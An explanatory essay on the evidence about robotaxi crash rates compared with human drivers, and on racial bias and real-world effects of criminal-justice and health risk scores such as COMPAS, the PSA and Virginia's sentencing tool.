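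Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of them its car had no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The 64 crashes include the "maybe" cases. Without them, 25 crashes would remain, and Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate.

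The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher according to IIHS's announcement, or 3% higher according to the study. But Waymo had only two crashes there, and one fewer crash would have made its rate about half the human rate.

The pattern of crashes suggests that the cars drive more carefully than people do. They ran into the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and other drivers ran into them from behind 13 times, 40% below the rate for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but this figure makes the driving look safer than it was, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, though three is too few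 to conclude anything.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average Waymo is compared with includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The average for careful, sober drivers would be harder to beat.

### Waymo's own figures and the New York dispute

In its own newer figures, from September 2026, Waymo said its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). For serious crashes, the company reported a 95% reduction (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

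Waymo's 82% is almost identical to IIHS's 81%, but the two were calculated very differently. Waymo put the human rate at 3.90 injury crashes per million miles in its data up to December 2025, while IIHS put it at 1.49. Waymo adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts more of its own crashes, which roughly offsets the higher human rate.

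The differences between the two methods don't cancel out everywhere. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human crash rate of 7.47, while IIHS estimates 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area as its baseline, but Waymo's cars spend much of their time in denser districts, where all drivers crash more often. IIHS's figure of 35% for the city may therefore understate the improvement, while Waymo's 90% for injury crashes depends heavily on its adjustments. Both methods support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the headlines suggest.

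A July 2026 report from New York seemed to contradict all of this. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* (Open Plans), researchers at Hunter College and an advocacy group compared Waymo's cars around the country with New York's for-hire fleet and found that, per mile, Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes involving a death or serious injury. For-hire drivers are a sensible comparison because robotaxis would replace them. According to City Journal, which is hostile to the report, the researchers largely concede that robotaxis are safer than typical drivers.

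The claim depends on very few crashes. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, traced a third of the evidence to a single crash in January 2025. A Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them, and that car bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. This implies three crashes in all, which fits Waymo's data up to December 2025. If Waymo's rate is 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers, those drivers would have had two crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as theirs would have three or more by chance about a third of the time. If the crash involving the stationary Waymo is left out, the two rates are equal. Gothamist reported that the researchers themselves have cited "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for serious for-hire crashes.

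### Why deaths are hard to compare

Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". The IIHS study has since provided much of the answer for injuries, at least for Waymo. We still don't know whether autonomous vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers, because deaths are so much rarer than injuries.

In the mid-2010s, Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with a death rate of *r* per mile has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving *n* miles without a death. For 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than average, it must drive enough miles without a death that an average fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = 3.0 ÷ *r*, which is about 275 million miles at the average U.S. rate.

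Waymo had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, just short of this distance, and has very probably passed it since. But those miles include the fatal San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla, and each death raises the distance required.

| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed if it is 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
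| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

The 2.2 figure comes from IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles. It is probably the better match because it covers the areas where Waymo operated, leaves out freeways, and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including any that was standing still. By that measure, 271 million miles are enough if Waymo has been in one fatal crash but too few if it has been in two. The conclusion is not yet secure, because one more crash, even one caused by another driver's speeding, could reverse it.

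IIHS found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million miles, which is only weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the rate above, human drivers would be in an average of about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and in none about a third of the time.

### What the records leave out

Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Without mileage, nobody can work out a reliable crash rate for any other company. Waymo supports fuller reporting, but legislation in Congress has stalled, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

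A rough estimate of Cruise's crash rate is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general, though it is too rough to rank the companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, and according to Luu's notes, the company drove more than 5 million miles before October 2023. If those were all its driverless miles, Cruise had up to eight such crashes per million miles, about twice the average human rate and six times Waymo's.

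The federal data don't include near misses. If the Nissan in San Francisco had stopped in time, there would have been no crash report, and probably nobody outside Cruise would have learned that its car had accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down in that situation.

Crash records leave out a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting it, even if somebody dies because help came late. By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Such incidents entered the crash data only when there was a collision, as on 17 August, when a Cruise car drove through a green light into the path of a fire engine with its lights and siren on. The crash injured the robotaxi's passenger, and the state then limited the number of cars Cruise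 could run.

### The closest thing to a dilemma

The NTSB report on Tempe also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, one of which slightly resembles the scenarios in the Moral Machine. An oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. Both options were bad and there was very little time, but a human made the decision, and avoiding a head-on collision meant damaging an unoccupied car rather than hitting another person. In 33 of the other incidents, another vehicle hit the test car.

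The federal reports could include a true dilemma, in which the software had to choose whom to hit. Teoh and colleagues sorted crashes by type and by which vehicle was mainly responsible, but didn't check whether the software had faced such a choice, and companies had redacted parts of nearly every description. A dilemma is unlikely among Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, however, because none was fatal, only five involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and the Waymo was standing still in 28.

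## The statistics of racial bias in risk scores

A single case is weak evidence that a risk score is wrong, because someone with a 70% chance of a new arrest may well stay out of trouble. *Machine Bias*, by Angwin and colleagues, nevertheless opened with two defendants from the Fort Lauderdale area of Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman gave chase. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth about the same and had already served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Over the next two years, Borden had no new charges, while Prater broke into a warehouse and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

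A score that is right about two times in three will produce many such pairs, in every combination of races. The reporters had to count the errors for each race to find out whether they fell more heavily on black defendants.

### How ProPublica tested COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant. The software dates from 1998 and had assessed more than a million people by the time Dartmouth published *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It uses 137 questions, none of them about race, which the defendant answers or officials fill in from criminal records. They cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The software then gives a score from 1 to 10,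 labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Northpointe told the reporters some of the factors it used but kept the calculation secret.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test. Through a public records request, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then matched these people to court records by name and birth date. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

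The reporters counted people as reoffenders if a new offence put them in jail within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, and they treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
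| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, which is the share of defendants with a new arrest who had been given a low score, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. So COMPAS's errors tended to overstate the risk for black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

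The gap remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as a warning, leaving out medium ones. Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap also persisted among defendants with few previous offences, including those facing only minor charges.

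ProPublica also claimed that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later conduct. This claim is less certain than the head counts because it depends on adjusting for age correctly. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age bands. If black defendants were younger within each band, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct the hidden formula and concluded that age affects the score along a curve. After they subtracted their estimate of that curve, the score no longer necessarily depended on race. But they were also guessing at a secret formula, so neither side's account of it is certain.

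### The vendor's reply and an error in the data

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS scores were racially biased. The response uses the same table but calculates the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants flagged with a medium or high score who had a new arrest. The PPV was 63% for the 2,174 black defendants flagged and 59% for the 854 white ones. Chouldechova confirmed that PPV was about equal for the two groups and that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had new arrests at about the same rate.

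There is a good reason to want a score to mean the same risk in every group. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of a new arrest for one group and a 40% chance for the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that anyone who used the score would then have an incentive to treat people with the same number differently according to their group.

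By the vendor's own standard, COMPAS scores were biased against women, but this got far less attention. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

Both sides had also worked from faulty data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein plotted the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had been observed for a full two years. ProPublica had correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36% to 45%.

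| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. Its main finding therefore stands. The correction weakens the vendor's case more, since the difference in PPV grows from about four percentage points to six. But this difference means that flagged white defendants were less likely to reoffend than flagged black defendants, so it doesn't suggest that the labels were harsher on black defendants. For both groups, a medium or high score was little better than a coin toss at predicting a new arrest.

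By 2019 this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Northpointe's statisticians also missed the error when they went through the data to rebut ProPublica.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

Chouldechova showed that a group's false positive rate follows from three other numbers:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged.
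- p is the base rate, here the share of the whole group who have a new arrest.
- PPV is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the score failed to flag.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

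If a risk score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. For example, if two hypothetical groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both, the false positive rate is 40% in the first group and about 17% in the second.

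| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Of these, missed | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged are arrested again, and the score flags 60% of those who will be arrested again. But among people who won't be arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

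A programmer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% without changing its PPV, but only by flagging far fewer people. The score would flag 214 members of group A instead of 500, and would miss 371 of the 500 who are later arrested again. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County and found that the false negative rate for black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

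Alternatively, the programmer could equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ. If the error rates for black defendants in ProPublica's original data had matched those for white defendants, about 70% of flagged black defendants would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. One way to do this is to set a higher cut-off for black defendants, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race. Chouldechova thought that giving up equal PPVs might be the best option in some cases, and found that allowing even small differences in PPV gives much more choice over error rates.

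Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They asked for three things. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 have a new arrest. People with no new arrest should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who have one. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

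p = (1 − p)x + py, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

For a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. For a base rate of 30%, x must equal about 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the score predicts every case perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to probabilities that a judge estimates without a computer.

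Northpointe could not have rewritten COMPAS to satisfy both standards while prediction remained imperfect and black defendants were rearrested more often. A gap in false positive rates therefore does not by itself show that something was wrong with the formula, which is what the phrase "biased against blacks" suggested. Julia Angwin, the lead reporter, still described the investigation as "proving" that the tool was biased in The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021).

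However, the theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap. In Barenstein's corrected data, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white ones. That ratio is the product of three factors: about 1.7 from the difference in base rates, 1.4 from the lower false negative rate for black defendants, and about 0.8 from their higher PPV. COMPAS could have had a smaller gap with a different cut-off or different error rates, but it would have missed more reoffenders or had more unequal PPVs.

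A difference in false positive rates can do harm even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova imagined a court that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled higher-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not be arrested again, the average difference in punishment between black and white defendants would then equal the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties ranged from zero to 12 months, black defendants in Broward who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than their white counterparts. Real judges don't follow scores this mechanically, but the example shows why a defendant might care about the false positive rate even if the score is calibrated.

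### An arrest is not the same as a crime

The base rates above measure arrests rather than crimes committed, and the police never solve most crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people counted as false positives in Broward County probably did commit another crime without getting caught.

Crimes that don't lead to arrest would matter less for comparing two groups if they were equally common in both. Suppose that 400 people out of 1,000 commit a new crime in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police patrol one more heavily. They arrest 300 of the 400 there and 200 of the 400 in the other. The measured base rates are 30% and 20%, even though people reoffended at the same rate in both places. A score calibrated to arrests would rate the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood 50% riskier, and nobody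 could detect the mistake from the arrest data alone.

Neither Northpointe's reply nor the theorem can rule out the possibility that enforcement explains part of the difference in base rates. ProPublica's false positive rates have the same problem, since they depend on the same arrests. Without a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police, no one can say how much of the difference reflects conduct and how much enforcement.

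### What a court owes any defendant

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of their COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Many people would still object to locking somebody up for a crime that has not happened. Others would object that defendants cannot understand or challenge the score. Narayanan doesn't claim to settle these arguments, but he thinks the focus on racial disparity crowded them out.

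The scores for violent crime partly support the objection. ProPublica counted 1,986 people whom COMPAS had flagged as a medium or high risk of violence. Only 389 of them (20%) had a new violent charge within two years, and the true share was probably lower, because Barenstein found the same dating error in this part of the data. Even if the errors had affected both races equally, about four out of five flags would still have been wrong.

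Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson on how dangerous someone must be to justify detention. Respondents chose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a particular crime, and they thought even short periods in jail were very bad. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. Surveys of this kind depend on people imagining jail accurately, but this one at least addresses how high the threshold should be, which a comparison of error rates between races cannot do.

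Defendants also have an interest in having their scores calculated correctly. James Rivelli, a white shoplifter with convictions for aggravated assault and drug trafficking, was surprised when reporters told him he had scored only 3. He had spent five years in prison in Massachusetts and guessed that Broward County hadn't counted it, although the software is supposed to include records from other states. Rudin and colleagues suspected that miscalculated scores were common. A defendant whose score is too high because of a typing error has a complaint unrelated to race, and secrecy makes the error hard to discover.

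Narayanan goes further and argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision. This usefully corrects research that treats fairness as a property of a formula. But the racial comparison got people to look at COMPAS in the first place, and a large gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate the system around it. Narayanan accepts a version of this in a textbook, where he and his co-authors describe such measures as diagnostics that can warn of discrimination, not as targets for programmers to hit.

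### Strangers on the internet and a two-factor formula

The case for using COMPAS also depends on whether it predicts better than the alternatives. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested this with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. The paper concluded that the software was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

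They then built their own formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The formula rated young people with many convictions as high-risk, which Farid called "kind of obvious".

Lay people matched COMPAS only in favourable conditions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the original experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result on the same data. But the original participants were told after each guess whether they were right, which judges seldom are, and about half of the defendants they saw had reoffended. For violent crime, where the base rate was 11%, participants without this feedback were right only 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS. They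 kept predicting too much violence even though the researchers told them how rare it was.

Anyone who predicted that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. Using records from one southwestern state, they gave participants extra details, such as information about employment and drug use. The half of the defendants whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, little better than the 50% expected from random choice. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an older rival of COMPAS, and 80% when ranked by a standard statistical model that the researchers fitted themselves.

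Barenstein's correction also makes COMPAS look weaker on simple accuracy. In the corrected data, its predictions are correct for about 66% of defendants, while predicting that nobody will be arrested again would be correct for about 64%. But COMPAS can to some extent identify which defendants are riskier, which a blanket prediction can't do. ProPublica found that people with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores.

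Lin's results weaken the claim that untrained people are as good as risk scores, but they don't show that COMPAS needs its other 135 questions. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, had told ProPublica that leaving out items linked to race, such as poverty and joblessness, would reduce accuracy. In Broward County the loss seems to have been negligible, and a court could check a two-factor formula by hand. Switching to that formula wouldn't remove the racial gap. If it had the same PPV for both races and black defendants still had a higher base rate, Chouldechova's equation would apply to it too.

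### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Bias in a risk score is sometimes much easier to trace and reduce. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who need extra help managing their illnesses, and by industry estimates they apply it to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Unlike ProPublica, the researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, and detailed records of what happened to the patients.

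The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically referred anyone above the 97th percentile of risk to a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses compared with 3.8.

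The bias came from the outcome the developers chose to predict. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the software estimated how much each patient would cost. Hospitals and insurers spend less on black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care. In this sample, black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. A score can be well calibrated for cost in both groups and still rank sick black patients below healthier white ones.

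The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Both figures measure a change in the scores, not how many patients got better care.

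Using medical spending to stand in for illness is like using arrests to stand in for crimes. Both scores predict what an institution does, but their users treat the prediction as a fact about the person. The hospital also had diagnoses and blood tests, so the researchers could measure illness separately from spending and give the software a better target. A court could do the same only if it knew who had committed the crimes that the police never solved.

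## What risk scores did once judges and police used them

In almost every court a risk score is only advice, so its effect depends on how judges use it. Both sides in the argument over COMPAS tended to overlook this and write as if a wrong score meant a wrong decision, while supporters of risk scores assumed that an accurate score meant a right one. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites a simulation in which an algorithm that decided whom to jail before trial cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population. But a judge can ignore a score, which prevents any harm from its bias and loses any benefit from its accuracy. A judge who follows the advice for some defendants and not others can also create a disparity that the score itself doesn't have.

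To find out which of these is happening, researchers have to compare what judges decide with and without a score. Checking scores against later arrests can't show this.

### A trial in Wisconsin

In mid-2017, Dane County in Wisconsin began what the researchers believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in criminal courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the early results. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges see at a defendant's first hearing after arrest. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime on a scale of 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. It uses the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race or sex. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a signed promise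 to come back.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the score and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Prosecutors couldn't see which number was next, so they couldn't steer a defendant into either group. The early results cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months.

| | Without the score | With the score |
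|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Higher bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made almost no difference overall, but its effect may have differed by sex. Women got signature bonds in 79% of cases without the score and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues called this evidence suggestive, and a five-point gap among only 400 women could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

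A hearing described by PBS Wisconsin suggests why the totals barely moved. The prosecution wanted $300 bail for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The court official called it "a close call" and chose a signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." If officials mainly use the score to decide close calls, most decisions would be the same without it.

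### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

The totals could stay the same even if the judge got better at choosing whom to release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an improvement in a slightly updated version of the data. This is hard to measure because nobody knows whether a person who got cash bail would have committed a crime if given a signature bond instead.

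Random assignment solves part of this problem. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives fewer of these people signature bonds in one group, the judge must have set bail for correspondingly more of them in that group. The same is true of people who would not commit a crime. Researchers can therefore compare the judge's mistakes in the two groups by counting only people with signature bonds, whose later conduct they can see.

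The 2020 figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Without the score, 22.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and then committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the score, the shares were 21.3% and 53.1%. Mistaken releases fell by about one percentage point, and unnecessary bail fell by a little less. The combined improvement is under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy.

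The judge's decisions matched the risk score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it. The judge still went against it in roughly 30% of cases, and in most disagreements the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision.

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits on how well the score alone would have done. They still concluded that it would have done worse than the judge, imposing unnecessary bail more often. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge. The early critics were therefore right to worry about courts that follow a score automatically, although the court in Dane County did not do so.

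Scores can be more useful in other settings. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimated that workers with an algorithm would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to focus more on information that complemented it.

### The limits of a trial with one judge

The Dane County figures rule out a large effect but not a small one. The analyses could easily have missed a true change of two or three percentage points in the share of signature bonds. An effect on violent crime would be even harder to detect, because only 109 people were recorded for it within 12 months. The researchers had planned for 30 months of cases and two years of follow-up, but both analyses use interim data.

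Another problem is that the trial had only one judge, who saw the score in half of the cases. Raji and Liu (2025) suggest in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that, because people like to be consistent, a judge who has to decide the other half without the score may develop a routine that largely ignores it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge who disagrees with a score follows it anyway 30% of the time if half of cases come with a score, and 50% of the time if all of them do. Suppose also that in 20% of all cases the score recommends bail and the judge would not have set it, and that there are no disagreements in the other direction. The trial would then find that the score raises the share of defendants with bail by 6 percentage points (30% of 20%), but a county that provided a score in every case would see a rise of 10 points (50% of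 20%).

The trial could also overstate the effect, because a judge may have a limited capacity to act on warnings and heed fewer of them when they come with every case. Raji and Liu simulated several judges with the Dane County data and varied how often each one saw the score. This changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men.

Imai and colleagues checked whether providing the score in one case affected later decisions and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this check reorders the cases but keeps the share with a score at one half, so it can't detect a habit that depends on that share. The objection is sound, but it isn't evidence that the judge had such a habit. The simulations assume the habit and calculate its consequences. Testing for it would require a trial that gives some judges the score in every case and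 other judges in none.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score statewide all at once, so judges didn't have to alternate between cases with and without it. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and it chose a risk score to do this. From July 2002, courts used the score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines otherwise recommended jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

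Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in outcomes for these defendants with changes for defendants who weren't eligible for the score, so that a trend affecting both groups, such as a general move towards longer sentences, would cancel out. They found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). Their *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives the figures for about 64,600 cases. The share of eligible defendants whom courts locked up rose by one percentage point, from 79%, and the share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points, from 19%. Neither change is distinguishable from zero.

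Virginia's judges did use the score. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. After the score arrived, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The state had intended the score only to reduce punishment, but judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter.

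This reshuffling could have reduced crime if the score had been good at identifying future offenders, but it was only slightly better than chance. In pairs of defendants where only one was later convicted of a new felony, the score ranked that defendant as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more information reached only 59%, so the developers could hardly have done better.

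Judges also resisted the score's treatment of young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added 9. Young people reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

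Even with this leniency, the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The relative increase for young defendants would have been 15 points, and their sentences would have grown by about half relative to those of older defendants. Full compliance would also have achieved the state's goal by lowering overall incarceration, by about 19 points if every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, or by about 7 if those due for prison had spent a year in jail instead.

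The results on race are mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a 12% increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants' sentences. In the half of courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, that increase was about 17%. Part of it came from the score, which rated black defendants as riskier on average. The rest came from judges, who were harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, which a test of the formula alone would have missed.

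Virginia's separate score for sex offenders was meant to lengthen sentences and could only recommend longer ones, but sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover. Several judges told them it helped to have a second opinion to point to if someone they had released committed another crime.

### Judges who ignored the score

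In a survey of Virginia judges that the 2019 version cites, only half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score. Another judge explained, "I also don't go to psychics." *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews in Virginia, found that use of the score also depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes where judges could send people.

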